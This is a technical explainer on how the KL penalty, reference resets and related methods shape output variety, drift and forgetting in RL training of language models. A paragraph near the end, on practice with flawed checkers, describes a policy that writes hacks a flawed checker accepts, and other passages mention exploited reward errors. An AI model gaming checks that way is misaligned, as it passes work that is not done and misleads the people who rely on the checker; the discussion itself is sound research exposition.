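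Two equally rewarded responses keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, so 9 to 1 stays 9 to 1 at any β. When the rewards differ, a small β turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability. At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by $e^{10}$, so two responses that were equally common end up at about 22,000 to 1. With an entropy bonus, the ratio also depends exponentially on the reward gap.

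GX-Chen and colleagues therefore regard collapse as the result of optimising the objective correctly, whichever algorithm is used. This explanation is convincing for graded rewards, where a gap of 0.1 may be just an error in the reward model. It explains less about verifiers that return 0 or 1, because the target distribution then leaves the variety among correct answers unchanged.

### Why the direction of the KL does not settle it

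People often attribute the loss of variety to the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, but the order matters only when the model cannot match a fixed target. A model that can match the target exactly will do so under either order. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, reverse KL penalises a model only where the model puts probability, so it can settle on one peak of the target and ignore the others. Forward KL penalises it for missing any part of the target, which encourages it to cover every peak.

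Swapping the order of the two distributions in the KL penalty also changes the target, as the comparison of KL estimators showed. If two responses have equal rewards, a 9 to 1 ratio between their probabilities still stays the same. If they are equally common but their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.01 the swap makes the new ratio 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1, which preserves more variety. In the earlier three-response example, the swap preserved less variety.

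### Rescaling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target. Under the usual penalty, two responses are equally probable at the optimum when

$$r(y_1) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1) = r(y_2) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)$$

Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) uses a good response that the reference model produces often as an anchor. It then raises the rewards of rarer good responses until the optimal policy gives them the same probability as the anchor. If the reference model produces the anchor nine times as often as another good response and β = 0.01, the rarer response needs a reward of only $1 + 0.01 \log 9 \approx 1.022$ instead of 1.

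GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved variety and performance in language models, on tasks with and without verifiable answers, and in a model that designs molecules. It worked with both forward and reverse KL, neither of which was enough on its own.

A drawback of the new target is that it discards the reference model's preferences among good responses. If two solutions are correct but one is clumsy, MARA's target makes them equally likely. It would also make a rare bad response as likely as the good ones if the reward function mistakenly scored it as good.

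### Why training can settle on one answer

Without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer earns the same reward from a 0-or-1 verifier as a policy that gives many different correct answers. The updates determine which of these policies training reaches. Dang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, REINFORCE and GRPO both end on a single answer.

The setting has $K$ correct responses with reward 1 and one wrong response with reward 0. Each response has its own parameter, and a softmax turns the parameters into probabilities. The policy draws fresh samples for every update, the updates are small, and GRPO skips any group whose rewards are all equal. Under these conditions, the probability of one correct response approaches 1 as training continues indefinitely, and which response it is depends partly on chance.

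Outputs become less varied partly because the more common of two correct answers gains probability faster. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show this by leaving out sampling noise, so that each response's parameter changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose that correct answers A and B have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and that all other answers are wrong. Both have an advantage of 0.5, but A's parameter rises at a rate of 0.15 and B's at 0.10, so A's lead grows. Sinha and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but with equal rewards the growth slows as the wrong answers disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero.

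Sampling noise causes the remaining loss of variety, as in the peakiness effect. An answer that becomes rare by chance is seldom sampled, so it has few opportunities to recover. An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses.

Real language models share parameters between responses, so reinforcing one solution can also make similar ones more likely. Training also stops long before the limit in the proof. Still, d'Aliberti and colleagues observed the predicted narrowing. They measured variety as the probability that two correct responses to the same problem are different solutions. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this probability fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three algorithms and five kinds of problem. The closed-form target would have left it unchanged, so the training process is the likelier cause.

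### Does the penalty preserve variety?

Researchers disagree about why outputs become less varied, partly because they use different standards for collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every response some probability if the reference does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. A response with odds of 1 to 22,000 meets this standard, even though hardly any user would ever see it.

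Dang and colleagues proved that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, equally good responses keep their initial proportions. The penalty therefore prevents collapse onto one answer but cannot restore variety that the starting model lacked. Sinha and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that the reward term still pushes the model towards collapse, that the penalty only opposes this pressure, and that developers must tune the penalty carefully.

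*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers, which would keep all of their variety. If the network cannot represent this distribution, it can only approximate it, and a small β favours accuracy over variety in that approximation.

In Dymetman's example, three of five responses are correct. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct responses in the reference's proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single response 88% of its probability. Their KL divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the narrow policy scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064. Lowering β brings the ideal target closer to always being correct while keeping the full variety of correct responses, but it may push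 an actual network towards collapse.

### Strong and weak starting models

The quality of the starting model may explain some of the conflicting reports. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as finding a path through a 100-node graph. A one-layer transformer first learned to imitate random paths and was then rewarded for valid ones. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems, but the number of different correct paths it found in 100 attempts kept falling until it gave only one path per problem. Accuracy on new problems also fell as the paths became less varied. A stronger penalty preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy.

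The analysis assumes that the choice of next node depends only on the current node and the destination. With a penalty, the probability of a next node is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{p/\beta}$, where $p$ is the chance that it leads to a valid path. Suppose β is 0.2 and only one next node can lead to the destination, which it always does. Training can multiply that node's odds by $e^5$, or about 148. This would raise a starting probability of 0.3 to 0.98, but a starting probability of 0.001 to only 0.13.

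Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps when the starting model is capable, because it preserves the variety of the model's outputs, but hinders a weak model because it keeps the model close to its original errors. Their main experiments varied the strength of the penalty but not the quality of the starting model, so they provide more direct evidence for the trade-off than for this explanation.

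d'Aliberti and colleagues' results show how much the effect can differ between tasks. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, and tried six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. They compared the penalty with replay, which stores one example of each correct solution found during training and keeps training the model on them. In the table, variety is again the chance that two correct responses are different solutions.

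| Task | Pass@8, β = 0.3 | Pass@8, replay | Variety, β = 0.3 | Variety, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan (planning with limited ingredients) | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.931 | 0.557 |
| MathIR (algebra by different routes) | 0.207 | 0.816 | 0.099 | 0.039 |

On PantryPlan, where the starting model already had high variety (0.91), the penalty preserved both success and variety. On MathIR, the same penalty left pass@8 at about a quarter of the level reached with replay and yielded little variety. The starting model was probably weak there, since even a seven-billion-parameter model from the same family began with a pass@8 of 0.227. These results fit Wang and colleagues' account. On graph colouring, replay balanced success and variety better than any of the penalties.

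### Scaling by inverse probability

Sinha and colleagues counteract the bias towards common answers by dividing each reward by the frequency of that outcome in the group. Suppose a group has eight correct responses, six with solution A and two with solution B. Their rewards become 1.33 and 4, and the group mean is 2, so GRPO makes A less likely and B more likely. With ordinary rewards, all eight would have an advantage of zero. In the noise-free model, the policy can settle where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward.

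On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region despite an entropy bonus. The scaled version covered all four and reduced the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the distance fell by less than a third.

Making each outcome's probability proportional to its reward works well when a verifier gives wrong answers zero reward, but less well with graded scores. If 1,000 mediocre outcomes each have a reward of 0.1 and one excellent outcome has a reward of 1, the model is 100 times as likely to produce a mediocre outcome as the excellent one.

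### Matching a distribution

Distribution matching trains the policy towards a target distribution over responses. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns each response in a group a target share of probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the shares favour high rewards. Responses with equal rewards therefore get equal target shares, even if the reference model gave one a much higher probability. The method adds a term to the GRPO loss that penalises the squared difference between the target shares and the policy's own.

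On text-based optimisation problems such as route planning, this method raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9%. On versions with images, the measure rose from 38.4% to 43.1%. Li and colleagues attribute collapse to reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis undermines that diagnosis, but the method could still help because it changes the target.

The evidence that it does so by preserving variety is indirect, because these scores measure solution quality. The method also divides each response's log-probability by its length before computing the policy's shares, which hides most imbalances. If one 100-token solution is nine times as probable as another, their computed shares are 50.5% and 49.5%.

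Matching is simpler when the developer knows the right distribution over a few categories. *MaD-RL* (2026) derives rewards for this case by comparing the known distribution with the category frequencies in the policy's samples.

### Replaying earlier solutions

Inverse-probability scaling and Li and colleagues' method adjust only the responses in the current group, so neither can directly raise the probability of a solution that the policy has stopped producing. Replay can, because it stores the solution and trains on it by maximum likelihood. It gives all stored solutions to a problem equal weight, however often the policy originally found them.

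Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised average pass@8 by 0.28 to 0.44 and variety by 0.13 to 0.29 across three models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Training 50% longer without replay did not match these gains. Storing only the first correct solution to each problem gave much of the benefit. When d'Aliberti and colleagues did this, pass@8 for the smallest model rose from 0.444 to 0.707, compared with 0.796 for full replay, and variety rose by 58% of full replay's gain.

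They also tested GAPO, which favours solutions that are rare in the current group, as inverse-probability scaling does. GAPO increased variety by 0.225 on average, compared with 0.320 for a version of replay, but it did better than replay on PantryPlan. They did not tune the competing methods for this benchmark, so the averages may understate how well those methods can perform.

Replay preserves only solutions that the policy has already found, and it needs a program that can tell them apart. No such program exists for most essays or advice. Sampling at a higher temperature needs neither stored solutions nor retraining, but its effect is unpredictable. For GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning disabled, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the average number of different correct solutions in eight attempts from 0.67 to 1.15 and lowered accuracy from 62% to 56%. For Kimi K3, raising it from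 1 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 97% to 21% and halved the number of different correct solutions.

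## When is the KL penalty dropped, reset or replaced?

Ziegler and colleagues needed the KL penalty partly because their reward model was reliable only for text similar to its training data. A program that checks answers does not have this weakness, and in 2025 many developers of reasoning models removed the penalty. Others kept it but updated the reference policy during training.

### DAPO removes the penalty

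In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued for removing the KL penalty. Training on human preferences is meant to adjust a model without moving it far from its starting point. Learning to write long chains of reasoning moves the model far away anyway, so they considered the restriction unnecessary. Instead of using a reward model, they gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the known one and −1 otherwise.

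The argument is incomplete, because a policy that moves far may not need all of that movement. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of languages, for instance, served no obvious purpose. But long responses can make a penalty more restrictive. If a policy differs from the reference by 0.05 nats per token, the total over 10,000 tokens is 500 nats. At β = 0.001, a penalty on the whole text then costs 0.5. (GRPO averages its penalty over the tokens, which avoids this growth.)

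Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation. The penalty requires the reference model's probability for every sampled token, so training must store a second model and run it over each response. For a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, the weights take 64 gigabytes. The extra pass needs about a third of the arithmetic of a gradient update, but skipping it reduces total training time by less than that because generating long responses is slow.

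Starting from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO reached 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. It also beat DeepSeek's 47% with the same base model, in half as many updates. Yu and colleagues added five changes one after another:

| Change | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38 |
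| Penalise overlong responses gradually | 41 |
| Give every token in the batch equal weight | 42 |
| Skip prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong | 50 |

These steps do not include removing the KL penalty, so the results do not show how much its removal contributed. Liu and colleagues' comparison of KL estimators is better evidence that a strong penalty can hold back learning. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, followed DAPO in leaving the penalty out.

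### ProRL resets the reference

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) keeps the KL penalty. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), ordinary training on verifiable rewards stalls after a few hundred updates because the divergence from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. ProRL therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's record of past gradients.

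In *Scaling Up RL*, a report from Nvidia, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used the same technique with β = 0.0001. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on about 136,000 tasks in eight successive runs. Near the end of the first run, the model's score on competitive programming problems fell sharply. Validation scores began to rise again after a reset, and they made further resets when progress stalled.

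The report gives average gains over the starting model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in following instructions and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on logic puzzles came from learning the answer format. The starting model put its answers in a box instead of the required tags, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic.

These results show that long training with resets can work, but not how much the resets helped, because each reset also cleared the optimiser state and the developers sometimes changed the data, the reward or the number of samples at the same time. In a separate test, GRPO without a KL penalty quickly lost entropy. Adding a penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced the drop in entropy, as did DAPO's higher clipping limit, so a KL penalty is not the only way to preserve variety.

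It is surprising that such a small β has any effect. With the $k_3$ estimator in the loss, which Liu, Diao and colleagues used, the penalty's pull on a token the policy has made more probable is less than 0.0001, whereas advantages are typically around 1. The pull reaches 1 only for a token the policy has made about 10,000 times less probable. The small pulls may still add up, because they consistently point towards the reference while the reward gradient varies from batch to batch.

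Other developers found a tiny penalty useful. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without one, and that β = 0.0001 prevented this. Zhang and Ba also needed a small positive β when they updated all of a model's parameters.

Liu, Diao and colleagues suggest that the case for removing the KL penalty applies mainly to base models, whereas their own starting model could already write coherent reasoning. DAPO started from a base model, and Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about strong and weak starting models from their planning experiments. However, neither the DAPO team nor Liu, Diao and colleagues tested both kinds of starting model.

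### What a moving reference no longer limits

With a fixed reference, the penalty restrains the policy's total movement. With resets, it restrains only the movement since the last one. Suppose that each stage of training reaches its optimum before the next reset. The first stage ends at a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, which becomes the reference for the second. After $n$ stages, the policy is

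$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{n\, r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a single stage with a penalty weight of $\beta/n$. In the earlier three-response example, two stages at β = 1 raise the share of C, the rare response with the highest reward, from 1% to 15% and then to 72%. The stages move the policy by 0.33 and 0.85 nats, but the final policy is 2.84 nats from the original. A third stage raises C's share to 97%. If C's reward is an error, resets remove most of the protection the penalty gave. Real training seldom reaches the optimum of each stage, so the effect is usually weaker.

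Zhang, Liu and colleagues replace the reference with the current policy either after a fixed number of updates or when a running average of the KL divergence per token exceeds a target. Under the second rule, the policy can keep changing after it reaches the target, because the reference is reset to match it. Their reference is also the policy that generated the samples, so the software can store its token probabilities in advance and keep only one model in memory during the update. This removes much of the penalty's overhead.

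Zhang and Ba move the reference gradually instead. At intervals, they set its parameters to

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\, \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1 - \eta)\, \theta$$

One method makes the reference an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters. The recommended setting is $\eta = 0.99$ with an update every ten training steps, so each update moves the reference 1% of the way towards the policy.

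Their equations show what this limits. Take one direction in parameter space in which the reward always pushes the policy by one unit per step, and let the penalty pull it back by a fraction $c$ of its distance from the reference. If the reference also moves at every step, the distance between them settles at

$$\frac{1}{1 - \eta + c}$$

while the policy keeps moving at $(1-\eta)/(1-\eta+c)$ units per step. With $\eta = 0.99$ and $c = 0.01$, the policy stays 50 units ahead of the reference and moves at half its unpenalised speed. After 1,000 steps it is about 525 units from the start and still moving. With a fixed reference, it would stop at 100 units. A running average therefore limits how fast the policy drifts, but not how far.

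On six mathematics benchmarks, Zhang and Ba's 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 43.0% before training, 50.3% after GRPO with a fixed reference and 52.8% after GRPO with the moving one. The moving reference also raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, so accuracy improved without a loss of useful variety in the answers.

### Distance from the policy that wrote the samples

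DAPO dropped the KL penalty on distance from the original model but kept PPO's clipping, which restrains the policy from moving far from the one that generated the current batch. These distances are separate, since a policy can be far from the original model and still be identical to the one that generated the batch. Drift from the original model can lead to exploited reward errors, strange wording and lost skills, while drift from the sampling policy can make the gradient estimated from the samples unreliable.

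Tool use has made the distance from the sampling policy harder to control. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert gives three reasons: tasks may take more than 20 turns, the model may change while a task is still running, and the mismatch between generation and training software remains. *Tmax* (2026) describes a method for training agents that use a computer's command line. Lambert, a co-author, says that instability in this training increased when tasks took more than ten turns and was absent when they took fewer than five.

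This has renewed interest in trust regions, limits within which an update based on existing samples should still improve the policy. Qi and colleagues start from the amount of probability that moves between the sampling policy and the current policy at a given token. This amount equals half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$, where $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio. PPO, however, checks the ratio only for the token it sampled.

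That single ratio can be misleading even before the policy changes. If one program gives a rare token a probability of 0.00001 and the other 0.00002, the ratio is 2 and PPO may clip the update, although the difference is negligible. Qi and colleagues' divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) can use the difference between the two probabilities instead. It ignores a token only if this difference exceeds a threshold and the update would widen it.

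With a threshold of 0.1, for example, DPPO would keep learning from the rare token in Qi and colleagues' earlier comparison but stop lowering the common token's probability. DPPO was more stable than GRPO even without fixing which sub-networks ran in a mixture-of-experts model.

In addition to the earlier worst-case bound, Qi and colleagues proved one that depends on the average movement. The guaranteed improvement is the approximate gain minus $4\xi$ times the expected total probability moved over a text, where $\xi$ is the largest possible reward. If 1,000 tokens move 0.00001 each on average and the maximum reward is 1, the subtracted term is 0.04, compared with about 2 in the earlier worst-case example. The guarantee can therefore still be useful for long texts if most tokens hardly change.

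A trust region around the sampling policy moves with the policy, so it doesn't limit total drift. A penalty towards the original model restrains harmful drift and can also stabilise training on old samples, as Shah and colleagues found in their asynchronous runs, but it restrains useful learning too.

### Does training without a penalty erase earlier skills?

Training on one task can make a model worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used an explicit remedy. According to Lambert, in *Regularization*, a textbook chapter, its developers added a term to the penalised objective that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text $z$:

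$$J(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the pretraining text counts. This text was added to "fix the performance regressions on public NLP datasets". The KL penalty covers only responses to the reinforcement learning prompts, while pretraining text covers a much wider range of subjects.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning needs such protection. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, either with GRPO, using a 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty, or with supervised training on the same prompts. They tried dozens of settings for the two methods, then compared models that had learned the new task equally well on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

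With GRPO, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at the new task, but with supervised training they fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. Lambert's chapter describes a similar contrast in a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues, in which models trained on directions such as "north" were tested on directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the unfamiliar directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training cut it to 1.3%.

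Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the policy. They trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many different policies could be perfect. The divergence from the original network on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while changes in its weights explained at most 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained only 71%.

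They also calculated which correct labels would require the least divergence from the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns, not on reinforcement learning itself.

A concurrent study by Lai and colleagues attributed reinforcement learning's advantage to learning from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the science task with four methods. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that used only correct answers stayed close to the original model. Supervised training and a method that learned from another model's right and wrong answers moved further from it. Sampling from the policy itself therefore kept the policy close to the original model.

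They also proved that an idealised policy-gradient method with 0-or-1 rewards converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. They model training as repeatedly keeping the correct samples and fitting the policy to them. In the earlier example with two correct answers, A at 0.3 and B at 0.2, the resulting policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, and its divergence is 0.69 nats. Ordinary gradient updates instead increase A's lead over B, and a policy that always answers A has a divergence of 1.20 nats. On-policy training can therefore stay fairly close to the starting policy without finding the closest always-correct policy.

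Shenfeld and colleagues' results support leaving out the penalty when forgetting is the main concern, the checker is reliable and the samples are fresh. But they did not compare runs with and without a penalty, and if divergence predicts forgetting, there is still a reason to limit it in long training runs. They also did not study frontier-scale models or training on old samples, which is common for agents.

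Keeping the policy close to the starting model by other means can preserve hacks that a flawed checker accepts, just as the KL penalty can. If the starting model solves a task correctly 30% of the time and writes such a hack another 10% of the time, the closest policy that always passes the checker writes the hack 25% of the time.

### Practice in 2026

Lambert's chapter reports that most implementations of training on human preferences still use a KL penalty towards a reference model. Developers usually set a small, fixed β, whereas Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted it to reach a target divergence.

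Recent recipes for training agents omit the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) describes asynchronous reinforcement learning on long tasks, and Lambert quotes its developers as saying they removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". He also says that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 (*Kimi K3*, 2026) have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Both teams instead discard updates for tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampling and training policies.

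*Tmax* found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so it set the penalty coefficient β to zero. Its nine-billion-parameter model solved 33% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and outperformed much larger models from earlier research.

Developers can still monitor the divergence without penalising it. Lambert shows a training run of OLMo 2 7B with β = 0. Over about a million responses, the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing. He regards this as healthy, whereas a very large divergence usually indicates a bug or a broken model.
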